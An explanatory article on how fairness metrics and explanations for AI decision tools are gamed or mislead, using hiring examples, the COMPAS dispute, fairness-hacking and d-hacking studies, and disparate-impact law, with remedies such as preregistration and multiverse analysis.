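# How fairness and explainability scores for AI systems are gamed

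## What fairness and explainability scores measure, and how they go wrong

Employers, banks and courts use AI systems to help decide who gets an interview, a loan or bail. Few outsiders can judge such a system by reading its code, so regulators and buyers rely on fairness scores, which compare how the system treats different groups, and explanations, which describe what drives its decisions. Both can look good while the system stays as unfair or as opaque as before. Sometimes a developer arranges this on purpose, and sometimes nobody intends it, but both cases produce a tainted outcome, a reported score that no longer reflects the property it is supposed to measure.

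### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A hypothetical hiring tool screens applications from 500 men and 500 women and selects 250 men and 150 women for interview. Sex is the protected attribute here, a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, which is 250/500 = 0.5 for men and 150/500 = 0.3 for women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives the impact ratio (or disparate impact ratio), 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Subtracting the women's rate from the men's gives the demographic parity difference, 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If the tool selected both groups at the same rate, the ratio would be 1 and the difference would be 0.

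In the United States, the usual test is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other federal agencies adopted (EEOC, 1978). A selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The hiring tool fails with a ratio of 0.6; it would have to select 200 women to reach 0.8. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small or if special recruiting made the applicant pool unusual. Agencies look mainly at the "bottom line", the result of the whole selection process. If a later interview round evened out the totals, they would not usually examine the tool's 0.6.

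The legal standing of the guidelines is now in doubt. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department, found them unconstitutional while they were still in effect, because they contemplate liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent. The opinion still allows statistics as one piece of evidence that an employer discriminated on purpose. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final withdrawal of the guidelines in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The 0.8 threshold is in any case used far outside employment law, often wrongly, as *Common fairness metrics*, from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, argues.

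### Error rates and calibration

Selection rates take no account of whether the people selected could do the job. Suppose that half of each group could, 250 men and 250 women, and that the tool's decisions fell out like this:

| | Qualified, selected | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, selected | Unqualified, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Women | 120 | 130 | 30 | 220 |

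A table of this kind is a confusion matrix. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the tool selects: 200/250 = 0.8 for men, 120/250 = 0.48 for women. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it selects: 0.2 for men, 0.12 for women. Equalised odds, a criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed, requires both rates to match across groups:

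P(Ŷ = 1 | A = men, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = women, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Here Ŷ = 1 means "selected", Y = 1 means "qualified" and A is the protected attribute. The equalised odds difference is the larger of the two gaps, 0.32 and 0.08, so the tool scores 0.32.

This criterion is attractive because a perfectly accurate tool always satisfies it. If only 150 of the women and 250 of the men had been qualified, a tool that picked exactly those 400 people would have had an equalised odds difference of zero and an impact ratio of 0.6. Whether that is fair depends on where the label "qualified" came from. If it came from managers who underrated women, the tool would reproduce their bias and still satisfy equalised odds.

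Many tools produce a score instead of a yes or no, and one fairness measure for these is calibration. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines calibration within groups to mean that, among the people in any group who receive the score r, a fraction r should turn out positive.

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and every group a

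Suppose the hiring tool gives everyone it selects a score of 0.8. It selects 250 men, of whom 200 are qualified, and 150 women, of whom 120 are qualified. That is 80% in both groups, so the tool is perfectly calibrated at this score, and its vendor could truthfully advertise that figure. Among the applicants it rejects, however, 20% of the men and 37% of the women are qualified, so no single score for rejected applicants could be right for both groups. Employers seldom find out how the people they rejected would have performed, so the data that would reveal this problem is usually missing.

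These metrics also conflict with one another. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet three conditions at once (calibration, equal average scores for the qualified people in each group, and equal average scores for the unqualified people in each group) only if prediction is perfect or both groups contain the same share of qualified people. The argument over COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use, centered on this conflict. Even a score that meets all three conditions can be useless. In the hiring example, where half of each group is qualified, an employer could meet them by giving all 1,000 applicants a score of 0.5, which wouldn't help identify who is qualified.

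All the metrics described so far use only the group, the decision or score and, in some cases, the true outcome. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" and proved that they cannot distinguish some situations that most people would judge differently, because those situations produce identical statistics. According to *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), a developer can also manipulate a score so that it appears calibrated, and someone who has only the scores and outcomes cannot detect this. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* points out that fairness itself cannot be observed directly, and each metric is a stand-in for it.

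### Explanations as evidence

Explanations are meant to give the reasons for a model's decisions, which these statistics leave out. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get the loan, so the fairness metrics show no problem, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. Four explanation methods often appear as evidence about cases like this.

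A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, fitted to imitate a complex one and used to explain it. It is usually scored on fidelity, the share of cases in which the two models agree. Fidelity doesn't show where they disagree. A tree that matches the hiring tool on 950 of the 1,000 applicants has a fidelity of 0.95, but the 50 mismatches could all be qualified women whom the tool rejected and the tree accepts. Fidelity also differs from faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually relied on. If the tool marks people down for career gaps and the tree uses past part-time work, the two may agree on almost every applicant for different reasons.

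Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a decision. LIME, one of the two common methods, explains one decision at a time. To explain why the tool rejected a particular woman, LIME makes many copies of her application, changes some features in each, and runs the copies through the model. It then fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. A large negative coefficient on "career gap" means that, among applications resembling hers, a gap tended to lower the score.

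SHAP, the other common method, borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The features are the players. The contribution of feature j is the average change in the model's output when j joins a set S of features whose values are already known:

φ(j) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features and v(S) is the model's expected output given only the features in S. Suppose a model uses two features, an applicant's experience and a career gap. Its average output is 0.4, which changes to 0.6 given only the experience, 0.2 given only the gap, and 0.3 given both. Experience then contributes the average of (0.6 − 0.4) and (0.3 − 0.2), which is +0.15. The gap contributes the average of (0.2 − 0.4) and (0.3 − 0.6), which is −0.25. Together they add up to −0.10, the full change from 0.4 to 0.3, and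 SHAP values always add up in this way.

A partial dependence plot describes the model as a whole. The analyst sets one feature to the same value in every record (say, ten years of experience), averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. The resulting curve is meant to show how the output depends on that feature.

LIME, partial dependence plots and the usual implementations of SHAP all query the model on altered inputs that do not resemble real cases. If every applicant is given twenty years of experience, for example, the data will include 23-year-olds with twenty years of experience. The model was not trained on such people, so its outputs for them may be close to arbitrary, and the explanation averages them in with the rest. This can mislead an honest analyst, and a dishonest developer can exploit it with software that recognises the odd inputs and treats them differently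 from real applications. SHAP avoids the problem in principle if v(S) averages only over realistic combinations of features, but those are hard to estimate, and many implementations fill in the missing features with values drawn from other people's records.

Popoola and Sheppard argue that no method that explains a trained model from the outside can certify that the model applies the same criteria to every group, because observational data cannot establish this without causal assumptions. If they are right, an explanation that shows a hiring tool giving heavy weight to sex is a good reason to investigate the tool, but an explanation that shows no such weight is only a weak reason to clear it.

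### The audit chain

Several parties contribute to a score before it reaches the public. The developer, a software company, builds the hiring tool and supplies the model, its documentation and often some of its own test results. The deployer, an employer, sets the cut-off for an interview, runs the tool on real applicants and keeps the records of who applied and who got through. An auditor computes the scores on an audit sample (a set of records or queries) and writes a report. The regulator may see only that report or a summary of it.

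Auditors get most of what they work with from the auditee, the developer or deployer under audit. In the US, the EEOC guidelines have employers keep the records on the impact of their own selection procedures, and employers with many applicants may keep only a sample, if it is appropriate and large enough. If an employer keeps no such records, agencies may infer adverse impact, but only if the group in question is under-represented in the job.

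How much an auditor can check depends on access. The most limited kind is a spreadsheet of past decisions. Hardt and colleagues observe that outsiders often have only the score itself, because the formula and the training data are not public. Black-box access is better because the auditor can send inputs and see outputs, for instance by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. But the auditor still cannot tell whether the model being tested is the one that screens real applicants. To check that, the auditor needs access to the model's parameters, its code and training data, and the logs of live decisions.

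### Goodhart's law, with and without intent

The general reason scores go bad is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea separately. According to *Building less-flawed metrics*, Campbell was concerned with people who exploit a metric, whereas Goodhart's point was that inferences fail when the rules change, which can happen even if nobody cheats.

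The harm from selecting on a measure depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model the measure as the true goal plus an error and examine the options that score highest. If the errors follow a normal bell curve, the measure loses its value only very slowly as selection gets stricter. If extreme errors are common enough, stricter selection makes the true result worse. They estimate that, with such errors, a measure with a correlation of 0.9 to the goal is safe only for picking roughly the top half of the options, and that picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. A developer who trains a hundred versions of the hiring tool and keeps the one with the best impact ratio is picking the top 1%. The chance error in a ratio from a large random sample is probably close to normal,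 but the gap between test conditions and real use may produce extreme errors more often.

Gaming a fairness score can mean three different things. One is deliberate deception. The standard comparison is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that AI developers could do the same. In the case of fairness, this is called fairwashing, which means presenting an unfair system as fair by manipulating what the auditor or the public sees.

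In favourable selection, by contrast, every reported number is true, but someone chose it after seeing the alternatives. The vendor who reports the 80% figure and omits the impact ratio of 0.6 is doing this, and may sincerely believe that 80% is the better measure. Fairness hacking means choosing metrics, groups or test conditions in this way. D-hacking means choosing a model for its fairness score on particular test data when that score does not hold up in use.

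A developer who tries in good faith to equalise selection rates can also end up with a misleading score. If the developer has data on very few women, the tool may learn to recognise qualified men but pick women more or less at random, at the same rate. The impact ratio is then 1.0, but qualified women are hardly better off. Hardt and colleagues note that this "can arise naturally" when training data for one group is scarce. A ratio of 1.0 looks the same whether it came from fraud, cherry-picking or bad luck with the data, so a buyer has reason to distrust it whatever the cause, though a court may need to know which it was.

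### Where a score can be tainted

There are six places where this can happen, and the hiring tool could go wrong at any of them.

| Place | How it could happen with the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Metric | The vendor reports that 80% of the selected men and 80% of the selected women are qualified, and omits the impact ratio of 0.6. |
| Model | The developer keeps whichever of many versions scores best on one set of test data, or equalises selection rates by picking women at random. |
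| Sample | The employer hands over all its records on men and on the 150 selected women, but only 150 of its 350 records on rejected women. The women's selection rate rises to 0.5 and the impact ratio to 1.0. |
| Answers | The developer connects the auditor to a fairer model than the one in use. |
| Explanation | The developer offers a surrogate model that leaves out sex and everything that stands in for it. |
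| Test of the explanation | The developer measures the surrogate's fidelity only on applicants for whom the two models were likely to agree. |

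## Choosing the metric, groups and test conditions after seeing the results

A vendor that wants a better fairness score can leave its system unchanged and look for a test that the system passes. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) compares this with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. In intra-metric hacking, the analyst keeps one metric and adds or removes attributes such as age, sex or race. In inter-metric hacking, the analyst keeps the attribute and tries different metrics. Scientists who p-hack nearly always want a significant result, whereas a vendor usually wants a gap between groups that is not statistically significant, and this difference affects which remedies work.

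### Many groups, one metric

Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people, randomly gave each 1,000 yes-or-no attributes, and assumed an algorithm that was right 75% of the time. They built no bias into the data, but some attributes still showed large gaps by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, an analyst can expect about 50 false alarms in 1,000 tests. Even with 20 independent attributes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests and so widens every confidence interval.

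They then trained a simple model on real data, the US Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, to predict how much health care people use. The model was right 86.4% of the time on the test data. The survey had 134 yes-or-no attributes, and for race the gaps, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Metric | Gap | Interval if race is the only test | Interval corrected for 134 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
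| Share of wrong predictions | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Selection rate | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

An analyst who tests only race finds three significant gaps, because none of the intervals includes zero. If the analyst tests all 134 attributes and corrects for the number of tests, only one gap is significant. The correction guards against false alarms, but a vendor could also use it to hide a real gap. The vendor would add 133 attributes that nobody asked about, apply the standard correction, and report no significant difference in true positive rates. The estimated gap would still be 12.1 points, but with an interval from −33.4 to 9.3, the test would be too weak to show whether the groups differ.

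### Many metrics, one group

Corrections for multiple tests do not help when metrics disagree for reasons other than chance. In another simulation, Meding and Hagendorff made the algorithm's accuracy differ by 0.7 between two groups and computed twelve metrics with corrected intervals. Three metrics still showed no bias. The first was the difference in base rates, which depends only on the true outcomes, so the algorithm cannot affect it. The second was the demographic parity difference, which ignores whether the algorithm selected the right people. The third was average odds, the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates. If one group's true positive rate is 0.7 lower and its false positive rate 0.7 higher, the gaps cancel out.

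The metrics gave conflicting results on the health survey too. Eight of the twelve indicated bias against Black people and four indicated bias against white people. Two indicated bias against widowed people and ten indicated bias against everyone else.

More data would not remove all of these disagreements, because some of them are mathematically unavoidable. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that links the quantities in a confusion matrix:

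FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates. The base rate p is the share of a group that is qualified, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected people who are qualified. Suppose that 500 men and 500 women apply through the hiring tool, and 300 of the men and 200 of the women are qualified. The tool selects 80% of the qualified people in each group, and 80% of the people it selects in each group are qualified. It therefore selects 300 men, 60 of them unqualified, and 200 women, 40 of them unqualified. The false positive rate is 60/200 = 0.30 for men and 40/300 = 0.13 for women.

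To raise the women's rate to 0.30, the tool would have to select 90 unqualified women. Only 160 of the 250 women selected (64%) would then be qualified, compared with 80% of the men selected. A useful tool can have equal predictive values and equal error rates only if the base rates match or if it never selects an unqualified person. Allowing small gaps helps little. Kleinberg and colleagues proved the related result for calibrated scores and also showed that a score can come close to meeting all their conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

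When base rates differ, every imperfect system fails some reasonable metric, so failing one proves little, and a developer can often choose which one to pass. This does not excuse every gap, however. In the original hiring example, half of each group was qualified, so the base rates were equal and nothing forced the gap of 0.32 in true positive rates. Even when base rates differ, the equation implies only that there must be some gap, and the vendor still has to explain why its own is so large.

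### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument of this kind began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. They counted medium and high scores as "higher risk" and found this:

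| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those not rearrested who had been rated higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Share of those rearrested who had been rated low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Share of those rated higher risk who were rearrested | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, relied on the third row. Equivant now markets Northpointe's software, and its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of bias. Northpointe called the unequal errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently.

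Chouldechova's equation shows why both sets of figures were right. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested, so a score with equal predictive values had to have unequal error rates. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, from December 2016, reports that four groups of researchers had reached this conclusion independently. It also describes an experiment where Chouldechova reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. The predictive value stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, so the revised scores met ProPublica's standard but no longer met Northpointe's.

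The argument for equal error rates is about harm to defendants. ProPublica replied to Northpointe that a score can serve judges equally well for both groups and still do more harm to innocent people in one of them. Chouldechova calculated that harm for a simple case. If everyone rated higher risk gets the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend is the gap in false positive rates times the range of penalties. With a range of ten months, the Broward County figures imply about two extra months for Black defendants who do not reoffend.

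Others hold that calibration is the right standard. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score of 7 meant a higher risk for one group than for another, a judge would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that fairness does not require equal error rates, because a plainly fair algorithm that predicts as well as possible can still have unequal error rates. In his view, calibration is the only one of the usual criteria that this argument does not rule out. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute responds that Hedden's argument does not apply to most machine learning systems, because they base their predictions on data from many people.

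Meding and Hagendorff call Northpointe's defence "arguably, the most famous case of fairness hacking", but add that nobody can say whether either side did it on purpose. If hacking means choosing a metric after seeing the results, the label seems wrong. According to ProPublica, Northpointe said it had designed the score to be equally accurate for all groups, which would mean it chose its standard beforehand. ProPublica published the figures that helped Northpointe as well as those that did not. The two sides really disagreed about which standard courts should apply.

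Even so, small choices in the analysis mattered. In its reply, ProPublica described the 45% as a share of the Black defendants rated higher risk, but it is a share of the Black defendants who were not rearrested. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants were not rearrested, so changing the denominator reverses the gap. The cut-off mattered less, since Chouldechova found that large differences in error rates remained at the higher cut-off some critics wanted.

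*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The predictive values in the table are therefore probably too high, but the mistake had little effect on the error rates. None of these figures show how closely arrests reflect crime. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, every row of the table is biased.

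### One model, 28 scores

An analyst can also keep the model and the metric and change only the test conditions. In *One Model Many Scores* (2024), Simson, Pfisterer and Kern measured how much this can change the score. Their models used US census survey data to predict whether people under 65 with low incomes had public health insurance, with race as the protected attribute. They combined nine design choices, such as the type of model and the cut-off, into 61,440 model designs. When every design was tested the same way, the equalised odds difference ranged from 0 to 1 and was only weakly related to accuracy.

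They then scored every model in 28 ways, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible result), without changing the model or its predictions. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart, and 5.80% received both a 0 and a 1.

The 28 tests came from combining three choices. The analyst could compare every racial group with every other and report the largest gap, or merge all the minorities and compare them with the white majority. The analyst could keep every group in the test data or leave out the groups that the developer had dropped from the training data. The analyst also had seven options for where and on whom to test: everyone, four limited to particular places, and two that left out people with a military background or non-citizens.

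Simson and colleagues show the effect on a model whose scores varied by a typical amount. With everyone included and every group separate, it scored 0.64. Leaving out the small groups brought this down to about a third. Merging the minorities brought it to 0.02, because a large gap for one small group barely affects the average of a much larger one. With the groups separate, testing in a single place gave scores from 0.38 to 1.00, depending on the place.

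However, 0.64 is not necessarily the true score. The smallest group made up about 0.01% of the training data, so its error rates in a test may depend on a handful of people. When many gaps are measured on so few people, the largest will often be large by chance. Some of the spread in the study is probably such noise. A vendor could give this as a reason for merging groups, and that would be reasonable if the vendor also reported the separate figures with their confidence intervals.

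Simson and colleagues studied one prediction task and say that their results do not show which choices matter elsewhere. The 94.51% also depends on their list of 28 tests, since a longer list would give a wider spread. The study does show that an equalised odds difference means very little unless the report also describes how the analyst grouped and chose the people in the test. The researchers took their options from common practice in machine learning papers, but the study is not evidence of how often vendors exploit such choices.

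### Unfairness to combinations of attributes

Testing each attribute separately can hide unfairness even if the analyst has no wish to hide it. Suppose the hiring tool receives 250 applications from each of four groups and selects them as follows:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 150 of 250 | 50 of 250 | 200 of 500 |
| White applicants | 50 of 250 | 150 of 250 | 200 of 500 |
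| Both races | 200 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 400 of 1,000 |

The tool's selection rate is 40% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants alike, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0 for both sex and race. But the tool selects only 20% of Black women and 60% of Black men, a ratio of 0.33. An auditor who receives one table by sex and another by race cannot detect this, because both tables would look the same if the tool had selected 100 people from each of the four combinations of sex and race. This problem is usually called fairness gerrymandering.

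Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, more than the number of applicants here, so most combinations would contain one person or nobody. The number of false alarms would also grow with the number of tests. An auditor therefore has to choose a few combinations, and if the vendor makes that choice after seeing the results, intra-metric hacking is possible again.

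### Fixing the test in advance and reporting every score

Selective reporting is hard to detect afterwards, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) found the same for explanations. One remedy is preregistration, or publishing the metric, groups and test conditions before anyone runs the test. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), which sets out an audit procedure for prices, requires the auditor to fix all of these choices before looking at the data. It also sensibly requires the whole confidence interval to lie inside a tolerance band for a pass, so a vendor gains nothing from a weak test. If the band were 5 points either side of zero, the interval from −33.4 to 9.3 in the health survey would not pass, even though it includes zero.

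Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, describe a test of how language models treat different communities in Iraq. Before running any model, they published four hypotheses, the metrics, the rules for excluding data and the corrections for multiple tests. They promise to log each later change with its date, reason and effect, and they count a finding only if it appears in two complete runs.

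They also state in advance how weak each test is. One test uses 50 pairs of requests that differ only in the group they mention, and checks whether a model refuses one version more often. If the model refuses only one of the two requests in 15 pairs, the test can reliably detect a bias only when about 84% or more of those refusals fall on the same group. Readers then know that a result of "no difference" doesn't rule out a fairly large one.

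Preregistration stops people from switching tests, but it does not make the test good. When Alseelawi and Aljumaily reviewed a first draft of their own questions, 24 of the 25 groups of items needed correction. Three prompts asked the model to be balanced or to treat both sides alike, which was the behaviour the researchers meant to measure. Preregistration also does not settle which metric is right. Northpointe could have registered equal predictive values as its metric in advance, and COMPAS would have passed. A vendor can also run the tests privately and register the one it already knows it will pass, so it matters that a regulator or buyer chooses the test.

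The other remedy is multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which analysts run every reasonable version of an analysis and report all the results. Simson and colleagues propose this for fairness scores. For a finished model, this takes little computation because all 28 tests use the same predictions. An auditor who has the predictions, the true outcomes and each person's group can run the tests without the vendor's help. If the published score is the best of the 28, the auditor can ask why that one was published.

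Someone still has to decide which versions are reasonable, and a vendor could pad the list with lenient ones. The authors also warn against using the method to find the most flattering test. Meding and Hagendorff doubt that reporting every metric is always wise, because metrics based on different ideas of fairness will give conflicting results and readers may conclude that fairness is relative. They would prefer analysts to report the metrics they can justify and explain why they dismissed the results of any others they show.

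A simpler step is for vendors to publish the four counts of the confusion matrix for every group. Anyone could then calculate selection rates, error rates and predictive values, which would remove much of the room for choice. The COMPAS dispute became productive because ProPublica had released its data, so Northpointe and several groups of academics could test their own standards on the same defendants. However, publishing counts for very small groups raises privacy concerns, and analysts are most likely to merge or drop those same groups.

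## Choosing the model that scores best on the test data

A developer can also keep the test fixed and change the model. Training involves many arbitrary choices, such as which records to learn from and which random numbers start the process, so the same data can produce thousands of slightly different hiring tools. If the developer tests many of them and keeps the one with the smallest gap between groups, the published score will usually be better than the tool's results on real applicants. This is called d-hacking, and even a developer who only wants a fairer tool can do it by accident. Developers can do the same with versions of a language model or with rival explanations, but the effect is easiest to measure in simple models.

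### Why the best score is too good

Two hiring tools can each judge 80% of applicants correctly but make mistakes about different people, so that one selects far fewer women than the other. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that model multiplicity undermines the common assumption that each prediction problem has one best solution and that any move towards fairness must reduce accuracy. They say that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with less disparate impact almost always exists.

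Searching through many models can therefore make a tool fairer. But the developer can only estimate each model's true gap from data on a limited number of people.

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of the hiring tool, and in the long run every version would select 50% of men and 35% of women. The true gap is 0.15 and the true impact ratio is 0.7, which fails the four-fifths rule. The developer tests each version on a different random sample of 200 men and 200 women. The standard error of each measured gap (the typical size of its chance error) is

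√(0.5 × 0.5/200 + 0.35 × 0.65/200) ≈ 0.049

On average, the lowest of 20 such estimates falls about 1.87 standard errors below the true value, at 0.15 − 1.87 × 0.049 ≈ 0.06. The developer would report a gap of about 6 percentage points for a tool whose real gap is 15. Each version has about a 13% chance of passing the four-fifths rule by luck, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 94%.

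Larger samples reduce the error. With 20,000 men and 20,000 women in each sample, the lowest estimate would be about 0.14, close to the true gap. If the developer tested every version on the same 400 people, the versions would share some of the chance error, and the best score would be less misleading. Real versions also differ in their true gaps, so the version with the best score is probably somewhat fairer than the rest, though by less than its score suggests.

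### The d-hacking experiments

Black, Gillis and Hall, in *D-Hacking*, tested this on two small datasets of 2,754 mortgage applications from Boston and 1,000 German credit records. They trained four common types of model and used Fairlearn to reduce the demographic parity difference, with gender as the protected attribute. They repeated this ten times, each time training on a random 80% of the records and testing on the other 20%.

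| Data | Model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on logistic regression's best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston mortgages | Decision tree | 10.61% | 12.79% |
| | Logistic regression | 20.08% | 6.74% |
| | Random forest | 9.47% | 10.92% |
| | Support vector machine | 9.01% | 8.40% |
| German credit | Decision tree | 8.92% | 6.27% |
| | Logistic regression | 9.22% | 0.80% |
| | Random forest | 8.59% | 3.59% |
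| | Support vector machine | 8.13% | 5.01% |

On the Boston data, logistic regression had about twice the average gap of the other models, but on its best split it looked like the fairest of the four. Its accuracy on that split was 92.56%, against an average of 92.27%, so a buyer who checked the accuracy would have noticed nothing odd.

The German result is weaker evidence that anyone would pick the wrong type of model, because the four averages lie within about a point of each other. The averages may also be too high, because each test set held only 200 people. If half were women and a model approved 70% of each sex in the long run, its measured gap would still average about 5 points, because chance differences in either direction count as a gap. Even so, a lender who reported 0.80% for a method that averaged 9.22% would be very misleading.

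Neural networks gave similar results. On the Boston data, one network had an average gap of 10.78%, the highest of the four tested, but a gap of only 0.69% on its best split. Black, Gillis and Hall also tried a training method designed to prevent fairness gerrymandering (unfairness to groups defined by combinations of attributes). Logistic regression trained with that method had an average gap of 9.85% over five splits of the German data, but under 1% on the first split.

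The experiments don't show how much of the 6.74% was luck. Each split produced a newly trained model, so the ten logistic regressions may really have differed in fairness. To find out, the researchers would have had to test the 6.74% model on further applicants, and they do not report such a test.

### When the applicants change

Even a score that isn't due to luck may not hold if the people in the test data differ from the people the tool will be used on, which researchers call distribution shift. The mix of groups or the share of qualified applicants may change. The link between features and outcomes can also change. For instance, past experience may matter less if an employer starts training its new staff.

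In a second experiment, Black, Gillis and Hall trained and tested models on mortgage applications from Suffolk County, which contains Boston, and then ran them on applications from a more rural part of the region. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.69% to 30.63%. Its accuracy also rose, from 81.89% to 91.82%, so a lender that monitored only accuracy would have thought the model worked better in the new area. Some of the change may be due to chance. The Suffolk accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of people out of 127, which suggests that the test set there had only 127 people or a small multiple of that.

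Their other test of this kind used thousands of census records and is more convincing. They trained four models on data from California and ran them on data from Tennessee, and the gap grew for all four. The support vector machine had the smallest gap in California, at 3.26%, but its gap rose to 11.48% in Tennessee, where logistic regression did better at 9.66%. A larger study of US states by Ding and colleagues, which Black, Gillis and Hall cite, found that fairness could get better or worse after such a move.

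Amsterdam ran into this problem with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications for investigation, as MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported in June 2025. In tests, an early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. The city reweighted the training data, and the gap shrank in testing. Before relying on the corrected model, the city piloted it on real applications and found new disparities, this time against Dutch nationals and women. It then dropped the project. A change in who applied, or chance, could explain why the good test result did not carry over.

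### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

In US law, a court may have to compare the model a company used with others it could have used. Disparate impact doctrine allows people to challenge a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group more than another. The Supreme Court adopted the doctrine for employment in 1971 in Griggs v. Duke Power, where an employer required a high-school diploma or an intelligence test for jobs in which neither was significantly related to performance.

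A claim has three steps. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer may then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity, known as a less discriminatory alternative. Courts have seldom reached the last step in lending cases, and regulators' cases usually settle before then, according to *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024).

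Model multiplicity could make that step much more important. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that companies should have a legal duty to search for less discriminatory models before using one in hiring, housing or credit. Developers already train and compare many candidates, so comparing them on disparity too is a modest demand, and developers are unlikely to find the fairer ones without a deliberate search. A rejected applicant usually lacks the data, money and computing power to search. The duty could be part of the company's defence at the second step, or regulators could impose it directly. No court had ruled on such a duty at the time of the proposal.

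A developer who obeyed such a duty would train many models and favour those with the smallest gaps, which is how the misleading 6-point score came about. Black, Gillis and Hall do not conclude that developers should stop searching. They point out that courts have long made plaintiffs prove that a disparity is more than chance, and they want companies that claim to be fair to meet a comparable standard. This seems right, because a developer can search and then check the chosen model on new data, rather than keep whichever model came first.

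Plaintiffs can also overfit when they propose a less discriminatory alternative to a company's model. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove that if no two applicants are identical, there is always a rule with perfect accuracy on one dataset and no disparity on another. Their example selects exactly the qualified people in the company's old data and everyone who has applied since. A court would reject this rule, but there is no sharp line between it and an ordinary model that has memorised its data. Developers normally check for overfitting by testing on data they held back, but by the time a case reaches court, no such data exists, because the plaintiff could have used all of it to build the alternative. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts must judge whether an alternative is likely to work in future, partly by asking whether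 it is much more complicated than the original.

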